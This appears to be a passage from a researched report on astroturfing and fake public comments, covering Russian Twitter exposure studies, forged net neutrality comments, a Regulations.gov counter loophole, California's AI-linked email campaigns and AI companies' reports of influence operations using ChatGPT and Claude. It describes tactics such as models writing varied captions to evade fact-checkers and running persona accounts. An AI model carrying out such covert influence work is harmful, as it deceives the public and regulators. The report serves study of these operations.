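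Most respondents saw far fewer than four Russian posts a day. About 15 people, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure. If the same split applied in the last month, each of them could have seen about 280 posts a day, and everyone else about 1.2. Exposure was also concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Donald Trump anyway. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

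A null result like this can rule out large effects but not small ones. Suppose researchers divide 1,500 people into equal groups with more and less exposure, and compare the shares voting for one candidate. The margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(0.25/750 + 0.25/750) = 5 percentage points

Surveying the same people beforehand can reduce the margin of error to about 2.5 points, if their earlier answers explain three-quarters of the variation in how they vote. But Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one point each, and a survey of this size could not detect a shift that small.

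The low exposure of most voters is therefore better evidence against a decisive effect than the missing correlation. To have such an effect, about one post a day would have needed to be extraordinarily persuasive, because voters also saw well over a hundred from the news media and politicians. The effect of very heavy exposure remains unknown because any estimate would depend on those 15 people. Neither team could assign exposure at random, and the strong partisans who saw the most posts had little room to become more partisan.

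Both studies also looked only at people who might have encountered the accounts on Twitter. Some Russian posts reached a wider public through journalists. Lukito and Wells reported in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2018 that 32 of 33 major American news outlets had published at least one story containing a tweet from the agency's accounts, usually as an example of what ordinary people thought. Both studies would have counted someone who saw the tweets only in such stories as unexposed.

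### Experiments with one vote and a few comments

Experiments have found effects from much smaller amounts of fake opinion. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where users could vote each other's comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments posted over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 one fake upvote and 1,942 one fake downvote, and left the rest alone.

A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. Both increases are relative, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have voted a comment up, 66 would do so after a fake upvote. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users compensated with upvotes. Fake upvotes raised scores in some subjects, such as politics and business, but not in others, such as economics and general news.

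Random assignment makes this strong evidence that fake approval attracts real approval, at least on that site. It suggests that the upvotes Druking's software cast on Naver could have attracted real ones. But an upvote doesn't show that a user's opinion changed, because some users may have already agreed with a comment and only noticed it because of its score.

In an experiment with 2,353 people, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) measured how pro-Russian astroturfed comments on three political issues affected readers' opinions. The comments shifted those opinions and made readers less certain of their views. They also tested three kinds of advance warning. Only a warning that rebutted the specific arguments in the comments gave any protection, and that protection faded with time.

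### Why the experiments and surveys disagree

The participants in the comment experiment were certain to see the comments, and nothing else competed for their attention. Eady and colleagues could only establish that a Russian post might have appeared on somebody's screen. A campaign's average effect on a population is

average effect = effect on a person who reads the posts × share of people who read them

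Suppose a set of fake comments moves each reader by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and 2% of voters read them. The average shift across all voters is 0.1 points, too small for a survey of 1,500 people to detect. A survey that found no effect would therefore be consistent with an experiment that found a 5-point shift among readers.

The audiences also differ. Experimenters can recruit people with no firm opinion on the subject, while the Russian tweets mostly reached committed partisans during an election that dominated the news. Amazon shoppers are more like the people in the experiments, since they look at ratings while choosing between unfamiliar products. That may be why fake reviews raised sales while the political campaigns had no detectable effect.

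The experiments leave out repetition, which could strengthen a real campaign's effect, and counterarguments, which could weaken it. They also tend to measure opinions soon after exposure. They are good evidence that fake opinion can influence people who notice it, but they cannot show how many people a real campaign influenced.

### Doubts about real commenters

Once people know that comments can be fake, they may stop believing the real ones, a harm that surveys of attitudes towards candidates or policies don't measure. The Advocate reports, for example, that supporters of a federal firearms agency's plan to change the form people fill in to buy a gun rose from 5.1% of commenters on 20 July 2026 to 54% within 72 hours. One commenter complained that the total number of comments had jumped from a little over 1,000 to 1,800 in a day, and called the new ones "clearly fraudulent" because most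 had the same text under different names.

The complaint could be right, but an honest form-letter campaign would produce the same pattern. If 800 genuine supporters of the plan had signed the same letter, the share in favour would have risen from about 5% to 47% in a day. This similarity lets fraudsters pass as supporters and lets opponents dismiss genuine supporters as fakes.

The report to the Administrative Conference of the United States that separated mass comments from forged ones lists among the risks a loss of public trust in particular rules and in rulemaking as a whole. There is little direct evidence of how large this loss is. A campaign could cause it even without changing anyone's mind about its subject, because exposing the fraud is enough to cause suspicion.

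Fakes can also bury useful comments. Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, wrote in 2021 that the 2017 flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments with relevant information. Balla (2024) warns that mass campaigns and computer-generated comments could drown out unique human voices. Forgery also harms the people whose names are used, because a public record attributes to them an opinion they may oppose.

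### Agencies must answer arguments, not count them

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law behind this process, lets people submit "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider the relevant material and explain the final rule. If somebody challenges the rule, courts check whether the agency responded to every significant issue raised in the comments.

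One comment with a serious objection can create more legal work for an agency than a million copies of "I support this rule". A court may throw out the rule if the agency ignores the objection, but the agency can answer the million copies in a sentence. The law does not require a person to read each of many identical or nearly identical comments, according to an earlier Administrative Conference recommendation quoted by the software company Texifter.

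*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they received. It is less clear whether they may do so. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151* observes that the law gives few clear answers about how much weight to give public approval. Three members of the Administrative Conference filed statements alongside its 2021 recommendation that show the range of opinion.

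Richard Pierce argued that the number of comments "should not, and cannot, be a factor" in a decision. He attributed mass, computer-generated and forged comments to one cause, the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote. He reasoned that nobody would pay for millions of comments if people stopped believing this.

May largely agreed and pointed out that both sides in the net neutrality fight must have expected numbers to matter, or they would not have spent so much on them. The spending is good evidence of what the organisers believed, but they could have been wrong or trying to influence politicians and journalists more than the FCC.

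Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote but thought ordinary people's views could still be relevant. Public affection for a species should not affect whether an agency lists it as endangered, because that is a factual question. But the Bureau of Land Management has to balance recreation and scenery against mining, and the right balance depends partly on what people value. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones on the Great Lakes and later abandoned them. Mendelson thought the Coast Guard would have discovered the public's resistance sooner if it had seriously asked for comments.

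Mendelson suggests that agencies treat a large volume of comments as a warning and investigate, for example by contacting the communities concerned. This would limit the damage from fakes because the agency would find out whether the opposition was real, but a forger could still waste the agency's time.

Mendelson also explains why a false name can mislead an agency even if nobody counts the comments. A remark about accessible bathrooms carries more weight if it comes from a wheelchair user. If someone invents the wheelchair user, the agency has received false evidence as well as an extra vote.

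### The official response to the net neutrality fakes

The FCC voted three to two on 14 December 2017 to repeal the net neutrality rules. It said in its order that it did not rely on comments without substance or on the many near-identical messages that merely expressed support or opposition. It also refused to delay the vote over the reported fake names, and it had not removed the suspect comments from the record.

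This position had a legal advantage, because if the decision didn't depend on the number of comments, no forged comment could have changed it. But an agency would have reason to say this whether or not officials had privately paid attention to the totals, so the order alone is weak evidence of what influenced them.

Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, repeatedly asked the FCC for records that could help trace the forgeries. In November 2017, he complained publicly that it had not provided them. The later investigation had to rely largely on the records of the companies that had supplied the comments.

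A federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's net neutrality repeal in October 2019. It told the FCC to reconsider some issues, including public safety, and struck down the agency's ban on state net neutrality laws. The court based its ruling on the FCC's legal powers and reasoning, not on how many comments were genuine.

Other judges dealt with the fake comments mainly in public records cases. In 2018 one ordered the FCC to give the journalist Jason Prechtel the email addresses of people who had uploaded comments in bulk. In 2020 another ruled that *The New York Times* was entitled to server logs that could help show where comments had come from. These cases helped outsiders investigate but could not undo the repeal.

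*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, concludes that such comments had not caused a crisis. It reports no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules, although the net neutrality docket had received more than 75,000 comments in a single second on nine occasions. The article draws on interviews with staff at four regulators and at the agency that runs the government's comment system. The staff knew how they processed comments, but they might not have noticed, or wanted to admit, that the number of comments had influenced a decision. The interviews were also not intended to be representative.

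### Advice from the Administrative Conference

The Administrative Conference (ACUS) gave different advice for each kind of comment in ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021):

- **Mass comments.** Agencies should have software that groups duplicates, and may post one example of each form letter. They may also invite organisers to file one comment with many signatures. Any total they publish should still include all the copies.
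- **Computer-generated comments.** Agencies should label them or store them separately where feasible, and use tests such as CAPTCHAs to check that a person is submitting the comment. If a final rule relies on such a comment, the agency should say so.
- **Falsely attributed comments.** People should be able to report a forgery in their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove it or take their name off. If the agency relies on the comment anyway, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket.

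This advice would have only partly solved the FCC's problem. Software that looks for exact copies would have missed the 1.3 million letters that Kao traced to one template. CAPTCHAs cannot stop a company from submitting a real person's name by hand. And people can report a forgery only if they discover it, which few would without searching a docket for their own name.

ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) states that the recommendations are not binding. In a footnote, they deliberately leave open what weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side, the question on which Pierce and Mendelson disagreed. All three members who filed statements asked the conference to take up the role of mass comments in a later project.

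ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it sought consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of AI tools. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), the consultants' work would lead to recommendations at a meeting in December 2027 or June 2028. PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026) reports that ACUS asked the public for information in October, with a deadline of 28 December 2026. The project description covers how agencies process comments and again does not mention the weight given to the number of comments.

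### Do agencies respond to mass campaigns?

Most research on this question concerns genuine campaigns, because researchers rarely know which comments are forged. The findings still help in judging the influence of fakes, since an undetected forged campaign should have about as much influence as a genuine one with the same text and signatures.

Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* lists the sponsors of 691 mass comment campaigns directed at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Environmental groups organised 411 of them (59%) and industry organised 198 (29%). The average campaign letter had 223 words, but one consumer group's own comment on a rule about power plants ran to 16 pages with detailed data. A 223-word letter can state a preference and perhaps one argument, but it has little room for the evidence an agency would need to change a technical rule.

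The results of campaigns vary:

- The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined 12 rules that would each have an impact of at least $100 million. Agencies did make changes in response to comments, but on rules that attracted a lot of attention they were least likely to accept objections to the legal basis of the rule.
- Judge-Lord, in *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, finds that agencies were more likely to discuss the fairness of a policy's effects on different groups when more commenters raised the subject. Discussing a concern does not necessarily mean changing the rule.
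- A 2026 campaign by duck hunters gave the US Fish and Wildlife Service pause over drainage in the Prairie Pothole Region, a breeding ground for ducks. The headline of Krebs (2026), in *Public Comment Periods Don’t Usually Matter Much to the Feds*, treats this as an exception and adds "for Now".
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, proposed letting companies report results twice a year instead of quarterly. By 8 August 2026, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the change, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The campaign group behind Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) complains that the SEC is pressing ahead.

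These findings do not isolate the effect of the number of comments. An important issue attracts more comments and more attention from officials, so the two can rise together even if officials ignore the comments. A large campaign also usually comes with lawyers, press coverage and meetings with politicians. Judge-Lord is more confident that pressure campaigns influence members of Congress, if mass comments are taken as a sign of a coalition's wider lobbying. Judge-Lord notes that many campaigns are also meant to attract attention and build support for later fights.

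Forged comments could have an indirect effect, because a politician who already favours a policy can quote the total as proof of public support. This matches the broadband industry's plan to give the FCC "cover" for the repeal rather than change its mind.

### How rare is a docket with 100,000 comments?

The size of a comment total affects how much attention it gets. Marcum and Paine analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, the website most American agencies use for comments. The dockets contained 19.77 million published comments, an average of 317 each, but a small number of dockets received most of them.

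The totals also limit how common very large dockets can be. If every comment had gone to a docket with exactly 100,000 comments, there would have been only

19.77 million / 100,000 ≈ 198 such dockets

That is about 0.3% of the dockets, and the true share must be lower because many comments went to smaller dockets. The analysis excludes the net neutrality comments because the FCC uses its own website. The net neutrality docket alone received more comments than all the dockets in the analysis combined.

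Large dockets are becoming more common. Agencies published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The increase does not show that fraud grew, since online form letters also became easier to send.

### The missing 332,000 comments on federal grants

In 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants that would let political appointees decide which research to fund. McKenzie (2026) reported 496,769 comments when the comment period closed on 13 July. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* gave the closing total as 341,699. The counter was updated once a day, so the two figures may come from different times. The summary of Kovac's (2026) *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change* even described the critics as hundreds of thousands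 of scientists.

Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, explained that the website's comment counter included numbers that commenters entered themselves. Anyone who attached a file could say that it represented several people and enter a number up to 999,999, which the website added to the total. They tested this on a Bureau of Land Management notice that had 310 comments. They entered 999,999, and the next day the website showed more than a million.

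This took less effort than any method of forging comments described so far. It required no names, accounts or templates, and a language model would not have helped. A single submission could produce a larger number than most real campaigns reach.

Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Six days later it also rewrote the description of the total. It did not correct the old figures:

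| Docket | Received | Posted | Explanation for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grants rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Disputed |
| Bureau of Land Management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, but an invented number is likely |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Probably form letters posted as single examples |

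Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers were close in most of them, so large-scale inflation was probably uncommon.

They treat the 164,654 posted comments as the true total for the grants rule. That figure is safer than 496,606, but it is better read as a minimum, because agencies sometimes withhold comments or post one copy of a form letter. An organisation could also have uploaded a genuine petition and entered the real number of signatures, which would have added real people to the higher figure without adding posted comments. Without the numbers that people typed into the form, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 331,952 gap came from petitions and how much was invented. In July, when about 50,000 comments were online, Haddad and Marcum thought the true total was probably close to that, but more than 100,000 others appeared later.

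The repair may discourage petitions, which ACUS had advised agencies to welcome because one petition with many signatures is easier to process than 50,000 copies of a letter. If the total now counts a petition as one submission, an organiser who wants a big number has to ask supporters to comment separately. A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum's July post made this objection and proposed accepting bulk comments only from organisations that can identify themselves, for example with a tax number.

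The dispute is more about how many comments were submitted than about whether they supported the rule. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 posted comments and found that 94% opposed the rule. Only about 16% were form letters. An invented number in the comment counter could not have affected this result, because the analysis used the comments themselves.

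### When a decision matches the fakes

A campaign's organisers may claim credit when a decision goes their way, and its opponents may blame the fakes. The cases described so far do not support such a simple test:

| Case | What the fakes wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utility bill, 1935 | Remove the death sentence clause | The House voted it down, but the final law contained a compromise version |
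| Net neutrality, industry's comments | Repeal | Repeal |
| Net neutrality, student's comments | Keep the rules | Repeal |
| British disposable vapes, 2023 | No restrictions | A ban from June 2025 |
| Southern California gas heaters, 2025 | Reject the rules | The agency's board rejected them by seven votes to five |

The net neutrality docket contained millions of fake comments on each side, so the decision would have matched one set whether or not the comments had any influence. It matched the smaller set, and there is no obvious reason why that set would have had more influence than the larger one.

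Party control of the FCC explains the 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules better than the fake comments do. A Democratic majority adopted the rules in 2015 by three votes to two, and a Republican majority repealed them in 2017 by the same margin. A Democratic majority restored them in 2024, again by three votes to two, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Knowing which party held the majority would have been enough to predict all three votes. Ajit Pai, the chairman in 2017, had also voted against the rules in 2015 and proposed repealing them before most of the fake comments arrived.

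The genuine comments support the same conclusion, since the FCC would have kept the rules if it had followed the unique comments. A study paid for by Broadband for America, the group behind the industry's campaign, counted 1.77 million unique comments against repeal and only 24,000 in favour, or 98.7% against, according to International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate*. The sponsor had no reason to exaggerate the opposition, and Kao found a similar share, 99.7%, by a different method.

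The fakes may still have had some effect. The Senate voted in May 2018 to overturn the repeal, but the House never voted on the proposal. Some representatives might have felt more pressure to act if the docket had shown almost no support for repeal. No published evidence shows that the fakes changed any representative's position, and most Republicans had other reasons to support the FCC.

The Southern California vote is harder to judge because it was close enough for one or two board members to have changed the result. The members knew that more than 20,000 comments opposed the rules, but businesses and local politicians also opposed them openly, and the evidence of forgery comes from only a few replies. An investigator could attribute the decision to the comments only with evidence such as a member's messages from before the vote, or a change of position that followed the comments and had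 no other likely cause. In the British case, by contrast, officials removed the fakes before they analysed the responses, and the government went on to ban disposable vapes.

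## What have operations that use generative models done differently?

In June 2025, Southern California's air board voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have pushed manufacturers to replace gas furnaces and water heaters with electric heat pumps. Heat pumps would have had to make up 30% of their sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. The air district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Nobody has established what AI did in the campaign over the rules, but politicians and journalists have since treated the vote as proof of what AI can do to public comment.

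### 20,000 emails to Southern California's air board

Matt Klink, the consultant behind the emails, told the Los Angeles Times that the advocacy platform CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns to the board. He did not answer questions about who paid or how much, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints the newspaper's investigation. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

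The volume of messages alone is poor evidence of forgery. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates", so 20,000 messages would require at most 4% of them to respond. If each letter went to all 13 board members and the total counted every copy, about 1,540 people, or 0.3% of those contacted, would have been enough.

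The replies from supposed senders are better evidence, but there are very few. If the five people who answered the air district were a random sample, the three denials would put the share of unauthorised letters between 15% and 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 letters. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, reports that a Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people, who all said they had not sent the emails. That makes seven denials out of nine, but the Sierra Club supported the rules, and people who feel wronged may be more willing to talk. The other two confirmed their letters, so at least some of the campaign was genuine.

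Staff also noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, and that several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, as Takemura reports. Both details suggest that software filled in and sent the letters, as advocacy platforms are designed to do, but neither shows whether the people named had agreed.

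CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its records could show whether this is true, as the suppliers' records did in the net neutrality case. A platform that collects consent online should be able to show when each person gave it. No formal investigation had begun in California by March 2026. Twenty-two state and local officials have asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a reprinted Sierra Club press release.

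The role of AI is even less clear than the question of consent. According to QOSHE, CiviClick's AI asks a client's supporters about an issue, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and turns their answers into a personal email. It also predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign. Clevinger denies that the company used its AI writing tools in this case. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes the district's review of the emails' language patterns and metadata, which made staff suspicious but did not settle whether the tools were used.

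Using AI to predict who will respond would leave no trace in the text. It could still matter, because finding willing people was the expensive step that the lead generators of 2017 skipped. A platform that predicted responses well could use AI to make an honest campaign cheaper without forging anything.

Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has reason to promote his own campaign. District insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, since most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a supporter of the rules who watched the hearing recalls that many board members cited concerned citizens in explaining their votes. One member who voted no said some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

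They may have had the emails in mind, or the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting, or the almost 40 local governments that Klink counts among the opponents. A federal prosecutor had also warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Even if the 20,000 emails decided the vote, that would not show that the software that may have worded them made a difference.

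### 85 emails in the Bay Area

There is firmer evidence of forgery from a smaller campaign around San Francisco. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, used a records request to obtain 85 emails sent to members of the Bay Area's air board. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 carried the names of people who had not consented, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). That is about 12% of the emails, and the share could be higher because the other 75 are not all known to be genuine.

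The emails asked for studies of the rules' social and economic effects. An industry coalition backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group, had sent them through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. Again, no published evidence shows what the AI did. One person could have written 85 emails in a couple of days, so a language model would have saved little time, and it would not have supplied the real residents' names the forgers needed.

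The emails went to board members rather than a public docket, so the people named could not come across them. In that respect the campaign was better hidden than the net neutrality forgeries, though it was a tiny fraction of their size.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The emails had already become public in March, so the donation is weak evidence that Chevron paid for them. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

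That spring the air district's staff recommended a one-year delay to the rule, which phases out gas water heaters. On 4 November 2026 the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and added flexibility for low-income households, according to Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026). The Sierra Club says its supporters sent 1,262 personalised messages and signed 9,394 petitions. The known emails from Speak4 were far fewer, which would have mattered if the board was counting messages.

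### A law against robots, prompted by forged names

California's legislature responded to the two cases with a bill, SB 1159, which excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" who takes part in government proceedings or requests public records. The bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, cited "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI" in Southern California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the state senate passed the bill 38–0, and it became law on 30 September 2026.

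Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. The two cases support their point about fraud, because a definition that excludes robots does not cover a company that files a letter in a resident's name, whether a person or a program wrote it. The committee's June analysis proposed an amendment that would fit the problem better by making it unlawful to falsely represent that a real person had engaged with the government.

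The version before the committee also let agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. The committee describes those tools as recognising audio, images and video, but the disputed comments were emails.

### A Russian-linked site before and after GPT-3

In 2023, the operators of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, accidentally published articles that still contained their instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3, such as a request for a particular political slant. Researchers at Clemson University had already linked the site to Russia. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) used the leftover instructions to identify when the site started using AI, 20 September 2023, and to compare its articles before and after that date.

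They found three things:

- **Output rose.** The site published more articles a day after it adopted the model.
- **The range of topics widened.** It could cover more of the day's news and so looked more like a real newspaper.
- **Persuasiveness held up.** In a survey experiment, American readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Few other studies cover one operation both with and without AI. But this one had no comparison site that continued without AI, and the news changed within weeks of the switch. The US House of Representatives removed its speaker on 3 October, and Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Any site covering American politics and foreign wars might have published more that autumn, on more subjects.

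Before using GPT-3, the site's staff had mostly copied articles from other outlets, which already took little work. GPT-3 therefore replaced copying and pasting rather than a room full of writers like the one in St Petersburg. It gave the operators text that leaned the way they wanted and did not match its source word for word. The result on persuasion fits this, because professional journalists had written most of the earlier articles. Matching them was an achievement for the model, but readers were no easier to persuade than before.

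DC Weekly's biggest known success owed little to its rewritten articles. In late 2023 the site carried a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. That December, the BBC reported that the rumour had reached members of the US Congress. The rumour started with a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and the operators passed it from site to site until its origin was hard to see. The machine-written news gave DC Weekly a convincing background, but people invented the story, supplied the supposed documents and arranged its route to American readers.

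### What AI companies found in their own logs

An AI company can read its users' requests, so it does not have to guess from the finished text whether a model wrote it. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in May 2024, described five, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The operators used OpenAI's models to write, translate and proofread comments and articles, and to fix computer code. OpenAI rated none of the operations above 2 on an impact scale that runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a policy response or violence.

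Some later cases look like ordinary astroturfing, except that a model wrote the text. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to attack a Taiwanese video game critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments, then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. They also used ChatGPT to draft performance reviews of their work, a use of AI that readers would never see. The Russian and South Korean operations had also spent time on internal reporting.

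The same report described a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write short comments in bulk supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. on TikTok and Facebook. Comments of a few words are easy to write by hand, so the model saved little effort on each one and was more useful for producing many different ones.

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (April 2025) describes a more unusual case, in which a commercial operator used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run more than 100 accounts for several clients. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers two of the most recent cases, which OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026. In all three cases, people or accounts did much of the work.

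| Operation | What the model did | What else it took | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network run for several clients | Wrote replies and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post | Over 100 accounts with fixed political personas | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts |
| Russian front research centre in Latin America | Helped fake leaked documents | Local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for | Some claims spread far enough to draw official denials |
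| Iranian fake journalists | Wrote social media comments | Seven invented identities and outlets willing to publish them | Nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but little attention for the comments |

Claude's role in the first operation has no close equivalent among the older ones. Druking's software could vote from many accounts, but a person had to choose the comments. In the first operation, the operator used Claude to judge whether a persona would plausibly react to a post. The operation was still far less autonomous than the swarms of independent agents that some researchers forecast, because a human operator had set up the personas and their political aims.

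The network's reach is harder to interpret, because contact with tens of thousands of accounts may mean only that the personas replied to them, whether or not anyone was interested. Anthropic noted that the operator seemed to prefer lasting engagement to viral posts, so the lack of a viral post does not by itself show that the campaign failed, or that it changed anyone's mind.

In the Russian and Iranian cases, the parts that spread furthest relied on borrowed credibility, from a research centre with real employees and a byline in a real publication. Both tactics are old, and the drug companies' "white hats" served the same purpose in 1993. The Iranian comments are a useful comparison because the same operators tried two methods at once, and the one that plainly used AI drew less attention. The article count doesn't measure readership, and it includes republished copies, so the journalists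 may have placed far fewer original pieces.

Official denials are a clearer sign that a claim had spread, but they are an imperfect measure. A government may deny a damaging document that few people have seen and so bring it to a larger audience.

### What the companies can't see

OpenAI and Anthropic can each see what an operator asks of their own model, ChatGPT or Claude, but not what the same operator asks of the other company's model or of one downloaded and run on the operator's own computers. An operation that divides its work between several tools will therefore look smaller in each company's report than it is. Two companies may also describe the same operation under different names, so adding up their cases would count it twice.

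In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead by other means. If the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

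Companies also choose which cases to publish, and usually do not say how many others they found or how they made the selection. They have reasons to publish cases that make them look watchful and the harm look limited, though their accounts may still be true. Outsiders can sometimes check the posts or websites that a report names, but they cannot check the requests sent to the model, which are the evidence that a model was involved.

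The low engagement in these reports therefore describes only the operations that companies detected. Suppose that 90 of every 100 operations are clumsy and attract nobody, while the other 10 are effective. If companies detected 45 of the clumsy operations and one of the effective ones, their reports would describe 46 operations, of which 45, or 98%, had failed. The true failure rate would be 90%, and the reports would miss nine of the ten operations that mattered most.

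A growing number of cases would be equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect more operations, better detection, wider use of chatbots in general, or a decision to publish more often. The reports are good evidence of what particular operators used a model for, but not of how common such operations are.

### Uses that a search for deepfakes misses

People who work in this field can describe uses of generative models that do not appear in a company's report. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The Taiwanese participants were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indian participants also included creators, such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

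Defenders in both countries had prepared for deepfakes, meaning realistic fake recordings or images of candidates. They saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sorted the AI portrayals of politicians they did find by two questions, whether the portrayal flattered or attacked its subject, and whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden:

| | AI obvious | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fakes", such as the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", such as a candidate's own speech dubbed into other languages |
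| **Attacking** | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to add a controversial statement |

Only the bottom right-hand cell fits what most people were looking for. Indian creators often deliberately made their use of AI obvious. One consultant had an image drawn in a cartoonish style so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and said the message got across anyway. Creators who worked under their own names also feared defamation suits and losing future clients, risks that were much smaller for anonymous accounts.

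Flattering cartoons are propaganda but not astroturfing, because nobody is pretending to be a crowd. The parts of the interviews about text are more relevant to astroturfing. Operators who wanted a hashtag to trend in India had ChatGPT write the captions, since fact-checkers would notice if hundreds of accounts posted the same words. An influencer explained that a person asked to write them "may not get that kind of variety". ChatGPT replaced the mail-merge template, but the operators still paid people to do the posting because labour was cheap.

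Daepp and colleagues call this varied repetition "AIPasta", after "copypasta", an internet term for text that people copy and paste. In Taiwan, a burst of such posts followed a government alert whose English translation wrongly reported a missile instead of a satellite. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such floods of posts to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic. The posts can crowd out other discussion even if they contain no false statements, so a fact-checker may have nothing to correct.

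Operations also used generative models for translation. Mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan had often exposed operations from mainland China there. Ethan Tu, the founder of the research group Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued with each other on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States. He thought real Taiwanese users could not have switched so quickly and so well. A team of bilingual staff could have, but it would have cost more.

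In one of the Indian examples, a consultant from northern India hired local staff in regions whose languages he did not speak. The staff used ChatGPT to translate what people were saying into rough English for him, which let him run campaigns anywhere in the country. Even somebody who read every post would not detect this use, because the model wrote nothing for the public.

Using AI to write comments does not hide what an account posted before. One interviewee hired an operation to post comments for her, then found that the same accounts had previously posted for the party she opposed. Deleting the old posts might have hidden this.

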